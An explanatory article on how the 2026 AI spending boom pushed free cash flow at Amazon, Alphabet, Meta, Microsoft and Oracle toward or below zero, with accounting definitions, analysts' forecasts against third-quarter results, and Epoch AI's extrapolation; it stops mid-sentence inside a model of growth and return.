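# The fall in Big Tech's free cash flow during the 2026 AI spending boom

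## What free cash flow measures and why Big Tech had so much of it

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from a period after paying its running costs and buying its buildings and equipment. The company can use it to pay down debt or reward shareholders, or keep it in the bank. Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) averaged a combined $45 billion a quarter in the six years after the Covid-19 pandemic began, according to the Financial Times' *Big Tech's $725bn AI spending spree* (May 2026). These four are called hyperscalers because they run data centres on the largest scale. In 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment, mostly for artificial intelligence, and their free cash flow dwindled. Analysts forecast about $4 billion for the third quarter, but it ended up negative. Free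 cash flow had turned negative a year earlier at Oracle, a database company that now builds data centres for AI developers.

All five companies were profitable throughout, but a company can report a large profit and still run short of cash.

### From profit to free cash flow

Profit is revenue minus costs, and accountants assign both to the period they belong to, whether or not any money has moved. The cash flow statement records only money that has moved. It includes operating cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in from its operations, and capital expenditure, or capex, which is the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex.

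free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

The second-quarter accounts that Meta (2026) published in July make a good specimen, because nearly every complication appears in them.

| Meta, April to June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Profit (net income) | 15.8 |
| Add depreciation and amortisation | 6.4 |
| Add pay in shares | 7.7 |
| Add deferred tax and small items | 1.5 |
| Add changes in working capital and other balances | 0.5 |
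| **Operating cash flow** | **31.9** |
| Subtract purchases of property and equipment | 30.1 |
| Subtract principal payments on finance leases | 1.0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **0.8** |

Depreciation is the share of an asset's cost that a company charges against profit each year of the asset's useful life. Amortisation is the same charge for intangible assets, such as patents. The company paid for the asset when it bought it, so the charge lowers profit without using cash, and the accountant adds it back. Paying employees in shares is similar because it lowers profit by the value of the shares but uses no cash. Deferred tax is tax that counts against this year's profit but falls due later.

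Working capital is the cash tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills, minus what the company owes suppliers and others. Meta's working capital changed little during the quarter because large changes nearly cancelled out. Unpaid customer bills grew by $4.4 billion, which reduced free cash flow. Costs that Meta had recorded but not yet paid grew by $5.9 billion, which increased it. These perhaps included some of the quarter's $2.4 billion in legal charges. If Meta had paid the additional $5.9 billion before the end of June, its free cash flow would have been about minus $5 billion. Such swings make a single quarter unreliable as a guide, so Amazon's headline figures cover the trailing twelve months, or the last four quarters combined.

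Meta's free cash flow was $784 million, 91% less than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). Its operating cash flow rose about 25% over the same twelve months, from $25.6 billion to $31.9 billion, but its purchases of equipment almost doubled.

Free cash flow excludes the money a company raises from or returns to its shareholders and lenders, such as new loans, dividends and buybacks (a company's purchases of its own shares). Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025. A company can sustain negative free cash flow for a long time by stopping dividends and buybacks, borrowing, selling new shares or drawing on its savings. When Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter of 2026, it still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

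### One purchase, counted twice

Suppose a firm has $50 billion of operating cash flow a year and spends $60 billion on servers that last six years. It charges $10 billion a year against profit. Its free cash flow is minus $10 billion at once. If the firm buys nothing more, if its operating cash flow stays where it is, and if one leaves out tax and everything else, the six years look like this (in billions of dollars):

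| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Capex | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−10** | **50** | **240** |
| Depreciation | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| **Profit** | **40** | **40** | **240** |

Free cash flow and profit eventually deduct the same total cost, but free cash flow deducts all of it in the first year, while profit deducts a sixth of it each year for six years. In any one year, the gap between the two measures is capex minus depreciation, and it stays wide as long as a company keeps raising its spending.

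The gap between profit and free cash flow also closes if the spending continues but earns nothing extra. Suppose the same firm buys $60 billion of servers every year, so its free cash flow is minus $10 billion each year. Its profit starts at $40 billion and falls by $10 billion a year as each new batch of servers adds its own depreciation, reaching minus $10 billion in the sixth year. The hyperscalers expect the new equipment to raise their operating cash flow, but whether it will is a large open question. Because depreciation lags the spending, a few years of record profit during a building boom are weak evidence that the spending is earning a return.

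Profit, unlike free cash flow, also depends on an estimate of how long the servers will last. If the estimate is four years instead of six, the yearly charge rises to $15 billion and first-year profit falls to $35 billion, while free cash flow stays at minus $10 billion. People disagree about how long AI chips last, which is one reason some investors prefer to look at free cash flow.

Alphabet's third quarter of 2026 resembled the first year of the example. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company's capex of $51.4 billion was 121% of its operating cash flow. Alphabet could honestly report both the profit and the negative free cash flow.

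Investment gains can widen the gap between profit and cash. Amazon (2026) reported a profit of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, more than three times that of a year earlier. Its pre-tax non-operating income included $53.4 billion in gains, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude. Amazon received almost none of this as cash, so it subtracted the gains from profit when calculating operating cash flow. In the same quarter, its spending on property and equipment, net of what it got back from sales and incentives, exceeded its operating cash flow by about $7.7 billion.

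Tax savings offset a little of the spending's effect on free cash flow. A US law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the cost of eligible equipment from their taxable income sooner, so a company that buys many servers pays less tax in the year it buys them. This raises its operating cash flow, from which it subtracts the cost of the servers to calculate free cash flow. Alphabet (2025) included the effect in its operating cash flow from the third quarter of that year. Meta paid $1.5 billion in income tax in the second quarter of 2026, down from $5.1 billion a year earlier, probably partly because of the law.

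### What each company subtracts

US accounting rules define operating cash flow but not free cash flow, so each company publishes its own version, and the versions differ.

| Company | What it subtracts from operating cash flow | Does it also subtract finance-lease repayments? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Purchases of property and equipment, after deducting money from sales and incentives | No |
| Alphabet | Purchases of property and equipment | No |
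| Microsoft | Cash paid for property and equipment | No |
| Meta | Purchases of property and equipment | Yes |
| Oracle | Capital expenditure | No |

A finance lease is a long lease that accountants treat much like buying the asset with borrowed money. Repayments of principal are therefore treated like loan repayments and excluded from both operating cash flow and ordinary capex. Meta subtracts them anyway because it considers both purchases and lease payments to be spending on the equipment it needs. This makes Meta's measure the strictest of the five. In the second quarter of 2026, the lease payments equalled more than half of Meta's reported free cash flow, which would have been $1.7 billion without them.

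Alphabet (2026) uses the plain formula. Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $32.0 billion and free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion for the year to May 2026, so it subtracted $55.7 billion. It also gave investors a lower capex figure, a "net cash outlay" of $48 billion, which according to MarketBeat (2026) accounts for about $8 billion of customer prepayments and timing effects. Microsoft has long subtracted the cash it pays for property and equipment, but the capex figure it announces each quarter also includes new finance leases. Subtracting that figure from Microsoft's operating cash flow therefore gives a lower free cash flow than the company reports.

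Amazon's results show how much the choice of formula can matter. For the twelve months to June 2026, it reported free cash flow of minus $7.6 billion. The figure would be minus $11.6 billion under Alphabet's formula, which does not count proceeds from equipment sales and incentives, and minus $13.2 billion under Meta's, which also subtracts repayments on finance leases. In its results for the third quarter of 2024, Amazon reported free cash flow of $47.7 billion for the previous twelve months and a stricter figure of $44.9 billion, which subtracted repayments on finance leases and similar obligations. By the summer of 2026, Amazon reported only the less strict measure in its results release.

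Christian Leuz, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, told the Financial Times that many hyperscalers' real free cash flows are "probably worse than what they call their free cash flows". He pointed to the discretion companies have over pay in shares and over leased data centres. He attached no number to this judgement, but the companies' accounts give some idea of the amounts involved.

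Pay in shares is the bigger item at Meta. Treating the second quarter's $7.7 billion as ordinary wages would lower free cash flow from $0.8 billion to minus $6.9 billion. Issuing shares uses no cash, which is the argument against this adjustment. Existing shareholders bear the cost instead, because each of their shares now represents a slightly smaller slice of the business. But this argument is weakened by related cash payments that free cash flow leaves out because they are recorded as financing. Companies often buy back shares to undo the dilution, and Meta also paid $4.3 billion that quarter for taxes on its employees' share awards. Subtracting those taxes alone would make the quarter's free cash flow negative.

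Amazon's principal repayments on finance leases were only $1.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, compared with $173 billion of purchases. Leases matter more because they change when costs reduce free cash flow. A company that buys a data centre subtracts the whole cost as it pays the builders, while a company that rents the same building subtracts the rent only as it falls due. In those twelve months, Amazon took on $24.9 billion of assets under operating leases (ordinary rentals, whose rent counts as a running cost) and paid $15.5 billion in cash on all such leases, old and new.

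Even when companies buy equipment outright, they can receive it before they pay for it. Over the same period, the value of property and equipment that Amazon had acquired but not yet paid for rose by $29.3 billion. None of that was in the reported minus $7.6 billion, but it will be in a later quarter's figure. So Leuz seems right about the direction, at least for these two companies, though much of the difference is cash that they have yet to pay and will count later.

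Free cash flow is still a useful measure despite these differences. If a company applies the same definition every quarter, its figures show its trend fairly, and the falls of 2026 are far larger than the differences between definitions. Comparisons between companies need more care, as does any claim that a company's free cash flow is just above or just below zero. Meta cautions in its release that free cash flow does not represent the cash it has available for discretionary spending.

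### The asset-light years

The four companies built up their cash in businesses that needed few physical assets per dollar of revenue, which investors call asset-light. Writing a program is expensive, but each additional copy costs almost nothing. A search page or social network needs servers, though each page view uses little computing power and an advertiser may pay well for it. The main expense was engineers' salaries, a running cost that is deducted before operating cash flow. Revenue could grow quickly without matching growth in equipment, so most of the extra operating cash became free cash flow. Phillips counts the old Meta among the greatest cash generators in American corporate history.

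Amazon fits this description least well. It was spending on warehouses long before it bought AI chips, and its free cash flow varied widely as a result, from $21.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2023 to more than twice that a year later.

The usual measure here is capital intensity, which is capex as a share of revenue. Microsoft's was 25% in December 2025, according to Bloomberg data in Advisor Perspectives' *Big Tech's 'Spend Little, Earn Lots' Formula Is Threatened By AI* (2025). That was more than three times its level ten years before, which implies a starting point of about 8% or less. The four companies together were on course to spend more than $380 billion on capex in their fiscal years then under way. This was a rise of over 1,300% in a decade, which implies that they spent about $27 billion a year in the mid-2010s.

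Most of the acceleration in capex came late. Struta (2024) put the four companies' combined capex at $58.9 billion in the third quarter of 2024, up from $37.0 billion a year earlier. Two years later, Alphabet alone spent nearly that much in a quarter.

By the end of 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had joined the most capital-intensive fifth of the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, according to Bloomberg's figures. They ranked well above oil and gas explorers, which must keep drilling, and telecommunications companies, which must keep laying cable. Jim Morrow, chief executive of the investment firm Callodine Capital Management, told Bloomberg that technology had become "the most capital intensive sector in the market".

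The ratio has its own distortions. Amazon's capex in 2025 came to about 18% of its sales, which sounds moderate next to Microsoft's 25%, but most of those sales were groceries, parcels and other retail business with thin margins. They swell the revenue without leaving much cash to invest. Comparing capex with operating cash flow gets round this, and the 2025 accounts of three of the companies allow it (in billions of dollars):

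| 2025 | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 | 92% |
| Alphabet | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 56% |
| Meta | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 62% |

Each company's capex here follows its own definition. Together the three spent about 70 cents of every dollar of operating cash flow on property and equipment, and still had $128 billion left. The change was easy to miss for so long because operating cash flow was growing strongly and could absorb several years of rising capex before free cash flow fell. But free cash flow is the difference between those two larger numbers, so it was bound to change faster than either in percentage terms. At Amazon it had already fallen, from $47.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2024 to $11.2 billion in calendar year 2025, while operating cash flow rose from $112.7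 billion to $139.5 billion.

AI needs so much equipment because training a model and running it both take a lot of computing. Training requires a vast number of specialised chips working together, often for months. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that the company was training its Llama 4 model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The finished model then needs chips to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Each answer takes far more computing than an ordinary web page, so a popular AI service needs more chips as its use grows. The old software business had almost no such cost. Rising demand has also strained the supply of hardware, and the Financial Times reported that higher prices for memory chips and other components were making each data centre more expensive to build and equip.

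The equipment also wears out faster than the assets of an oil company or a phone network. Alphabet planned to spend about 60% of its 2026 capex on servers and the other 40% on data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). A data centre building can last for decades, but servers with a six-year life need replacing several times in that period, so the companies will have to repeat much of this spending even if they stop expanding.

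## The May 2026 forecast and what the third quarter brought

By the spring of 2026, the four companies had told investors roughly how much equipment they would buy that year, so analysts could estimate how much cash would be left. On May 8, the Financial Times published a forecast based on analysts' estimates compiled by the data service Visible Alpha. Analysts expected the four companies to have a combined free cash flow of about $4 billion in the third quarter (July to September), compared with the post-pandemic average of $45 billion. They expected free cash flow for all of 2026 to be the lowest since 2014, when the companies' revenues were about a seventh as large.

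Analysts expected Amazon to spend about $10 billion more than it brought in over the year. They thought Meta would burn cash in the second half and Microsoft in at least one quarter. They expected Alphabet's free cash flow to stay positive for the year but fall to its lowest level in more than a decade.

Free cash flow was forecast to fall to $4 billion, but some readers took that figure as the size of the drop. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment* reported that the companies' free cash flow was falling "a projected $4 billion". A drop of that size would have left about $41 billion and would hardly have been newsworthy.

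A few days earlier, the brokerage Jefferies had similarly forecast that the four companies would spend 92% of their 2026 operating cash flow on capex, up from 41% in 2023, according to *AI capex boom strains hyperscalers' cash flow* (2026). With capex of about $700 billion, that would leave roughly $60 billion in free cash flow for the year.

### What a consensus estimate is

Analysts at banks and brokers keep spreadsheet models of the companies they follow, with forecasts for each line of the accounts in the coming quarters. Data services such as Visible Alpha, Bloomberg and Zacks collect these forecasts and publish the average, which investors call the consensus estimate. Before Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2025, the average forecast of the 16 analysts Zacks surveyed was a profit of $2.26 a share, according to AP's *Alphabet* (2025). Alphabet reported $2.87, or 27% more.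 Twelve analysts had also forecast its revenue after advertising commissions, and their average was only 3% too low.

Revenue is usually the easiest line to forecast. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reported that Alphabet's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.2% above Visible Alpha's consensus. Free cash flow is much harder to forecast. Suppose analysts expect operating cash flow of $170 billion and capex of $166 billion, which leaves $4 billion. If operating cash flow is then 5% lower and capex 5% higher, errors that would each look minor alone, free cash flow is about minus $13 billion.

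The consensus also depends a little on who compiles it. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives Visible Alpha's estimate of Alphabet's third-quarter 2026 revenue as $127.9 billion, while other outlets gave $128.2 billion. Alphabet reported $127.6 billion, so one reporter could call the result roughly in line and another a miss.

### How the spending plans grew

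Analysts rely heavily on guidance, a company's own public forecast, to predict capex. Companies update it when they report quarterly results, so investors saw four versions of each company's spending plan in 2026.

| Planned capex for 2026, $ billion | January–February | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | up to 190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
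| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | about 140 (an outside estimate) | about 190 | 175 | 170 |
| **Together** | **630–660** | **up to 725** | **720–745** | **720–740** |

The figures for the start of the year, July and October come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally on his blog Platformonomics. In the April column, Amazon's figure comes from the Financial Times article, Meta's from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026), and Microsoft's from The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). Alphabet's is the figure it raised in July, according to *美股業績丨Alphabet Q3業績遜預期 自由現金流驟降* in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報. The figure is evidently missing a zero in that article.

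The top ends of the April plans add up to $725 billion, the figure in the Financial Times' headline. They exceed the top ends of the first plans by $65 billion, the increase the newspaper showed in a chart.

Microsoft accounts for $50 billion of that increase, and its row is the least reliable. Its financial year ends in June, and The Next Web gives $190 billion "for the year" without saying which year. The apparent cut to $175 billion in July may therefore reflect a different twelve months rather than a change of plan. Some of the increase also came from higher prices instead of more equipment. Microsoft told investors that higher component prices would add $25 billion to its capex, and Meta cited rising costs when it added $10 billion.

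After the May forecast, Amazon raised its spending plan by $20 billion and Alphabet raised its plan by $15 billion. Based on figures in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), Amazon's new plan was 72% above the $128 billion it spent in 2025. The October changes were small. Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering data-centre capacity late.

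Analysts reacted to these plans more than they anticipated them. The Next Web cites Reuters figures showing that the consensus forecast for the year's AI capex rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. If the forecasts and the plans cover the same companies, analysts began the year at least $145 billion below what the companies were about to announce. By July the consensus was in the middle of the companies' own range. Analysts still had to guess which quarter the spending would fall in and how much operating cash would come in to cover it.

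### What the third quarter brought

The four companies spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, by Fitzgerald's count, which includes finance leases. This was 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. Three of five tech giants had negative free cash flow, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a round-up from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| | What analysts expected in May | Free cash flow in the third quarter, $ billion |
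|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About −10 for the year | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | Positive for the year | −9.1 |
| Meta | Negative in the second half | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Negative in at least one quarter | +18.6 |
| **Together** | **About +4 for the third quarter** | **About −26** |

The May forecast was therefore about $30 billion too high. Amazon burned more than three times as much cash in one quarter as analysts had expected for the whole year.

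The headline of Amazon's results gives free cash flow only for the trailing twelve months, so the quarterly figure has to be calculated. Amazon (2026) reported minus $42.4 billion for the year to September, compared with minus $7.6 billion for the year to June. The $34.8 billion difference slightly overstates the quarter's outflow, because the later total also drops the same quarter of the previous year, when Amazon generated about $1.3 billion. The outflow for the quarter was therefore $33.5 billion, as net purchases of $75.9 billion exceeded operating cash flow of $42.4 billion (which matches the size of the yearly outflow only by coincidence).

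Part of the miss came from spending increases that Amazon and Alphabet had not yet announced in May. If they spread the extra $35 billion evenly over the second half of the year, about $17 billion of it fell in the third quarter. But analysts had known about the increases since July, and their forecasts just before the results were still too optimistic.

The Bloomberg consensus for Amazon was minus $7.7 billion, according to 董 in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，"吓蒙"了市场*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. This figure deserves some caution because it matches, to the decimal, what Amazon burned in the second quarter. Either analysts expected a repeat or someone copied the wrong figure. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, reported the outflow for the year but gave no consensus for it.

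If the figure is right, analysts' forecast was $25.8 billion too high, and nearly all of the error was in capex. Amazon's capital spending, before proceeds from sales and incentives, rose from $54.2 billion in the second quarter to $77.3 billion in the third. That $23.1 billion increase is almost as large as the forecast error. Amazon may have spent the money earlier than expected. It kept its plan of $220 billion for the year after spending about $172 billion in nine months, which leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, so either its spending will fall sharply or the plan is too low.

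At Alphabet, analysts mainly misjudged operating cash flow. They expected free cash flow of minus $2.7 billion and capex of $55.1 billion, according to 信報 and 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), which implies operating cash flow of $52.4 billion. Alphabet's capex was lower than expected, at $51.4 billion, but its operating cash flow was only $42.3 billion. A European Union fine and a build-up of inventory explain a good part of that shortfall of about $10 billion.

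The other two companies, Meta and Microsoft, came closer to expectations or beat them. Meta's free cash flow fell to minus $2.12 billion from $10.63 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). This fits what analysts had said in May about Meta's second half. 王 reported that Microsoft's cash flow was better than the market expected, but did not give the expected figure.

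One of the May forecasts will probably prove wrong by the end of the year. Alphabet's free cash flow was $10.1 billion in the first quarter and negative $5.9 billion in the second, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet's AI capex problem grows*. After the third quarter, the total for the year was about negative $4.9 billion. Alphabet's guidance implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Even at the low end of that range, it would need about $68 billion of operating cash flow that quarter to end the year above zero, 60% more than in the third quarter.

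The combined total of minus $26 billion uses each company's own definition of free cash flow, but Amazon's and Meta's departures from the plain formula nearly cancel out. Under that formula, Amazon's outflow would be $1.4 billion larger, and Meta's would be perhaps $1 billion smaller if its lease repayments were similar to those of the second quarter. New finance leases make a bigger difference, because Microsoft includes them in its announced capex of $45.2 billion but not in its free cash flow.

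### Why the yearly total was still positive

Over the twelve months to September 2026 the four companies still had $62.4 billion of free cash flow between them, by Fitzgerald's count.

| Twelve months ending | Combined free cash flow, $ billion |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 209.1 |
| June 2026 | 150.6 |
| September 2026 | 62.4 |

The Financial Times's post-pandemic average of $45 billion a quarter comes to $180 billion a year. The four companies were therefore still generating more cash than average in September 2025, but a year later they were generating about a third of the average.

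More than half of that fall came in the last three months, when the total dropped by $88 billion. The twelve-month window lost the third quarter of 2025, when the four companies generated about $62 billion, and gained the third quarter of 2026, when they burned $26 billion. The other three quarters, from October 2025 to June 2026, together contributed about $88 billion, which kept the total positive, but their average of $29 billion was already well below the norm.

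Amazon also greatly reduces this total. Its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months, so the other three must have generated about $105 billion. As recently as March, Amazon had reported a positive trailing-year figure of $1.2 billion. The next update will replace the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2026, and the combined total will fall again unless the four companies generate at least as much free cash flow in the new quarter.

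### Epoch AI's extrapolation

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reached much the same forecast without using analysts' models. It took the operating cash flow and cash capex of the four companies and Oracle from their regulatory filings and fitted an exponential curve to each total. The data ran from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and capex about 70%. Epoch AI extended both curves and found that they crossed around the third quarter of 2026, when the five companies' combined free cash flow would be zero. 24/7 Wall St. cited the result in mid-June.

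One can check the date roughly by hand. If capex grows 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow grows by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or about 1.38, each year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent 69.5% of their operating cash flow on capex in 2025, and the middle of that year is a fair date for the average. After *t* more years the ratio is:

capex ÷ operating cash flow = 0.695 × 1.38^*t*

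It reaches 1 when *t* is about 1.1 years, which is August 2026. The calculation leaves out Microsoft, which had more cash to spare, and Oracle, which had less, but its result falls in the same quarter as Epoch AI's date.

Epoch AI found that the crossing could fall anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, depending on where the operating-cash-flow data started. Adjusting for the seasons delayed it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects so much of its cash at the end of the year. The forecast, which Epoch AI describes as a simple extrapolation, does not model whether the new data centres will make operating cash flow grow faster.

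The forecast date was accurate for the group as a whole, but less so for individual companies. The four companies' combined free cash flow was negative $26 billion in the third quarter, even without Oracle, which analysts did not expect to generate cash again until its 2030 financial year.

| | Epoch AI's crossing date | What had happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Negative since 2025 |
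| Amazon | About mid-2026 | Trailing-year total negative from June 2026 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative from the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive in the third quarter of 2026 |

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative three quarters earlier than forecast, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet's free cash flow turns negative* (2026). Meta's turned negative a year earlier than forecast. Judging the forecast by single quarters is somewhat harsh, since a company can have a bad quarter before its trend lines cross, and Meta was only just below zero. Alphabet's two negative quarters in a row are harder to attribute to chance.

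The extrapolation arguably did no better than the analysts. Four billion dollars is close to nothing for companies that spend over $200 billion a quarter, so both methods predicted that free cash flow would fall to roughly zero in the third quarter. Neither predicted how far below zero it would go. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $162 billion on capex in the quarter, by each company's own definition, against $118 billion of operating cash flow. The trend in the hand calculation would not have reached that ratio, 1.38, until the summer of 2027. One quarter is weak evidence of a new trend, especially if Amazon did bring some of its purchases forward. But Fitzgerald's broader measure of capex had grown 84% in a year, clearly faster than the 70% that Epoch AI had extrapolated.

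## Amazon: paying for data centres years before they earn

Amazon's outflow of $33.5 billion in the third quarter was larger than the four companies' combined shortfall. Its free cash flow had been shrinking for almost two years by then, while its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), grew increasingly fast. AWS rents computing power, storage and AI models to other organisations, and most of Amazon's capital expenditure goes into it.

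### The $1.2 billion figure

In its first-quarter results, published in April 2026, Amazon reported that its free cash flow for the twelve months to March 2026 had fallen 95% to $1.2 billion, from $25.9 billion a year earlier. Operating cash flow rose 30% over the same period, to $148.5 billion.

Free cash flow was much worse in the first quarter of 2026 alone, at minus $17.2 billion. Amazon brought in $26.0 billion from its operations and spent $43.2 billion on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives. In the same quarter of 2025, free cash flow was minus $7.2 billion. Amazon's cash flow is weak at the start of the year because it pays many of its suppliers after the holidays. In the first quarter of 2026, reducing what it owed suppliers used $8.7 billion, and reducing its other unpaid costs used another $8.0 billion.

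The Associated Press corrected D'Innocenzio's story in October, which had said that Amazon's cash flow fell to $42.4 billion when Amazon had actually lost that amount.

The trailing-twelve-month figures remove the seasons and show a steady decline until the summer of 2026, followed by a plunge.

| Twelve months ending | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Net purchases of property and equipment, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion | AWS sales growth in the latest quarter |
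|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 | 19% |
| March 2025 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 | 17% |
| June 2025 | 121.1 | 103.0 | 18.2 | 17% |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 | 20% |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 | 24% |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 | 28% |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 | 37% |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 39% |

The total fell below zero in a quarter that otherwise went well. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) noted in *Amazon postQ* that revenue and operating income (profit before interest, tax and investment gains) beat analysts' estimates in the second quarter.

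Some of the growth in operating cash flow came from lower tax payments. Amazon paid $8.7 billion of income tax in the twelve months to March 2026, down from $12.7 billion a year earlier, although its operating income rose 19%. The 2025 law that lets companies deduct equipment costs sooner probably explains much of the drop. If Amazon's tax payments had grown as fast as its operating income, its operating cash flow would have risen about 25% instead of 30%. Amazon will owe some of the difference in tax in later years.

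### From $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion

Two changes account for the whole swing in the year to September 2026.

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Free cash flow, twelve months to September 2025 | 14.8 |
| Add the increase in operating cash flow | 37.6 |
| Subtract the increase in net purchases of property and equipment | 94.8 |
| **Free cash flow, twelve months to September 2026** | **−42.4** |

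Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29%, while its net purchases of property and equipment grew 82%. For each additional dollar that its operations brought in, it spent an additional $2.52 on them. Analysts expected a considerably lower ratio for the four companies and Oracle together, with capex rising by $1.57 for each additional dollar of operating cash flow between 2025 and 2027, according to a Reuters figure cited by The Next Web.

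If Amazon had kept its purchases at the previous year's level, the same operating cash flow would have left it with $52.4 billion in free cash flow. This comparison overstates how much free cash flow Amazon gave up by spending more, because AWS could not have grown so fast without new equipment.

The strain did not show in Amazon's profits. In the third quarter the company had operating income of $28.1 billion, or 13.9% of sales, its highest operating margin ever. AWS produced $17.8 billion of this from less than a quarter of the company's sales. AWS's sales rose 39.3% to $46.0 billion, the fastest growth in nearly five years, and its operating margin rose from 34.6% to 38.7%.

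Amazon could report a record margin alongside a record outflow because depreciation lags spending. If everything Amazon bought in the third quarter lasted six years, the $75.9 billion of net purchases would eventually add about $3 billion to each quarter's depreciation. Buildings last longer, so they would add less, and depreciation on equipment starts only when Amazon puts it into service.

A good deal of the spending was outside AWS. Fitzgerald, who includes finance leases, attributes $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion of third-quarter capex to AWS. That is 65%, but his post says over 73%, so one of his numbers must be wrong. His growth rates imply that capex outside AWS jumped from about $11 billion in the second quarter to about $28 billion in the third. Amazon's spending plan also covers robots, chips and satellites. If the split is roughly right, data centres explain the year's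 outflow better than the sudden drop in the third quarter.

### Jassy's argument

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, defended the spending in Amazon's spring 2026 letter to shareholders. AWS has to pay for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear before it can charge customers for using them. The wait is usually six months to two years, depending on the item. The assets then earn money over their useful lives, which Jassy puts at five to six years for chips, servers and networking gear and more than 30 years for data centres.

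He expects each batch of equipment to produce attractive free cash flow a couple of years after it enters service. But when AWS is growing very fast, Amazon has to pay for the next, larger batch before the last one has earned much. He says this leaves free cash flow "challenged" in the early years, until the first batches are earning and revenue grows faster than capex.

Jassy also defended the spending by saying that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity AWS was paying for in 2026, much of which would bring in revenue in 2027 and 2028. He cited a commitment of over $100 billion from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In April, he repeated the argument to analysts and put customers' commitments to use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, at more than $225 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

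Later figures support Jassy on the commitments. AWS's backlog reached $578 billion by the third quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to a Wallstreetcn account of the October call. Herrera reported that Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether or not it uses them. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, but the doubts about such demand are separate from Jassy's claim about timing.

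### A model of growth and return

A small model can test the claim about timing. Suppose that a company's only income comes from its equipment, and that each $100 it spends on equipment returns $30 a year for six years, starting a year after the purchase. The $100 brings back $180 in total, an annual rate of return of about 20%. These round numbers are illustrative, as Amazon does not publish the equivalent figures.

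If spending grows 70% a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the hyperscalers, then for every $100 the company spends this year, it spent $59 last year, $35 the year before, and $20, $12, $7 and $4 in the years before that. The $137 of equipment bought in those six years is in service and returns 30% of its cost, or $41. The company's returns therefore cover only 41% of its current spending, even though all its investments are good ones.

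With *g* as the yearly growth of spending, the general formula is:

share of spending covered = 0.30 × [1/(1+*g*) + 1/(1+*g*)² + … + 1/(1+*g*)⁶]

| Yearly growth of spending | Share of current spending that returns cover |
|---|---|
| 0% | 180% |
| 10% | 131% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 40% | 65% |
| 70% | 41% |

The company breaks even when spending grows 20% a year, the same as its rate of return. This is true by definition. The rate of return on an investment is the rate *r* at which its future payments, discounted to today, are worth exactly what it cost:

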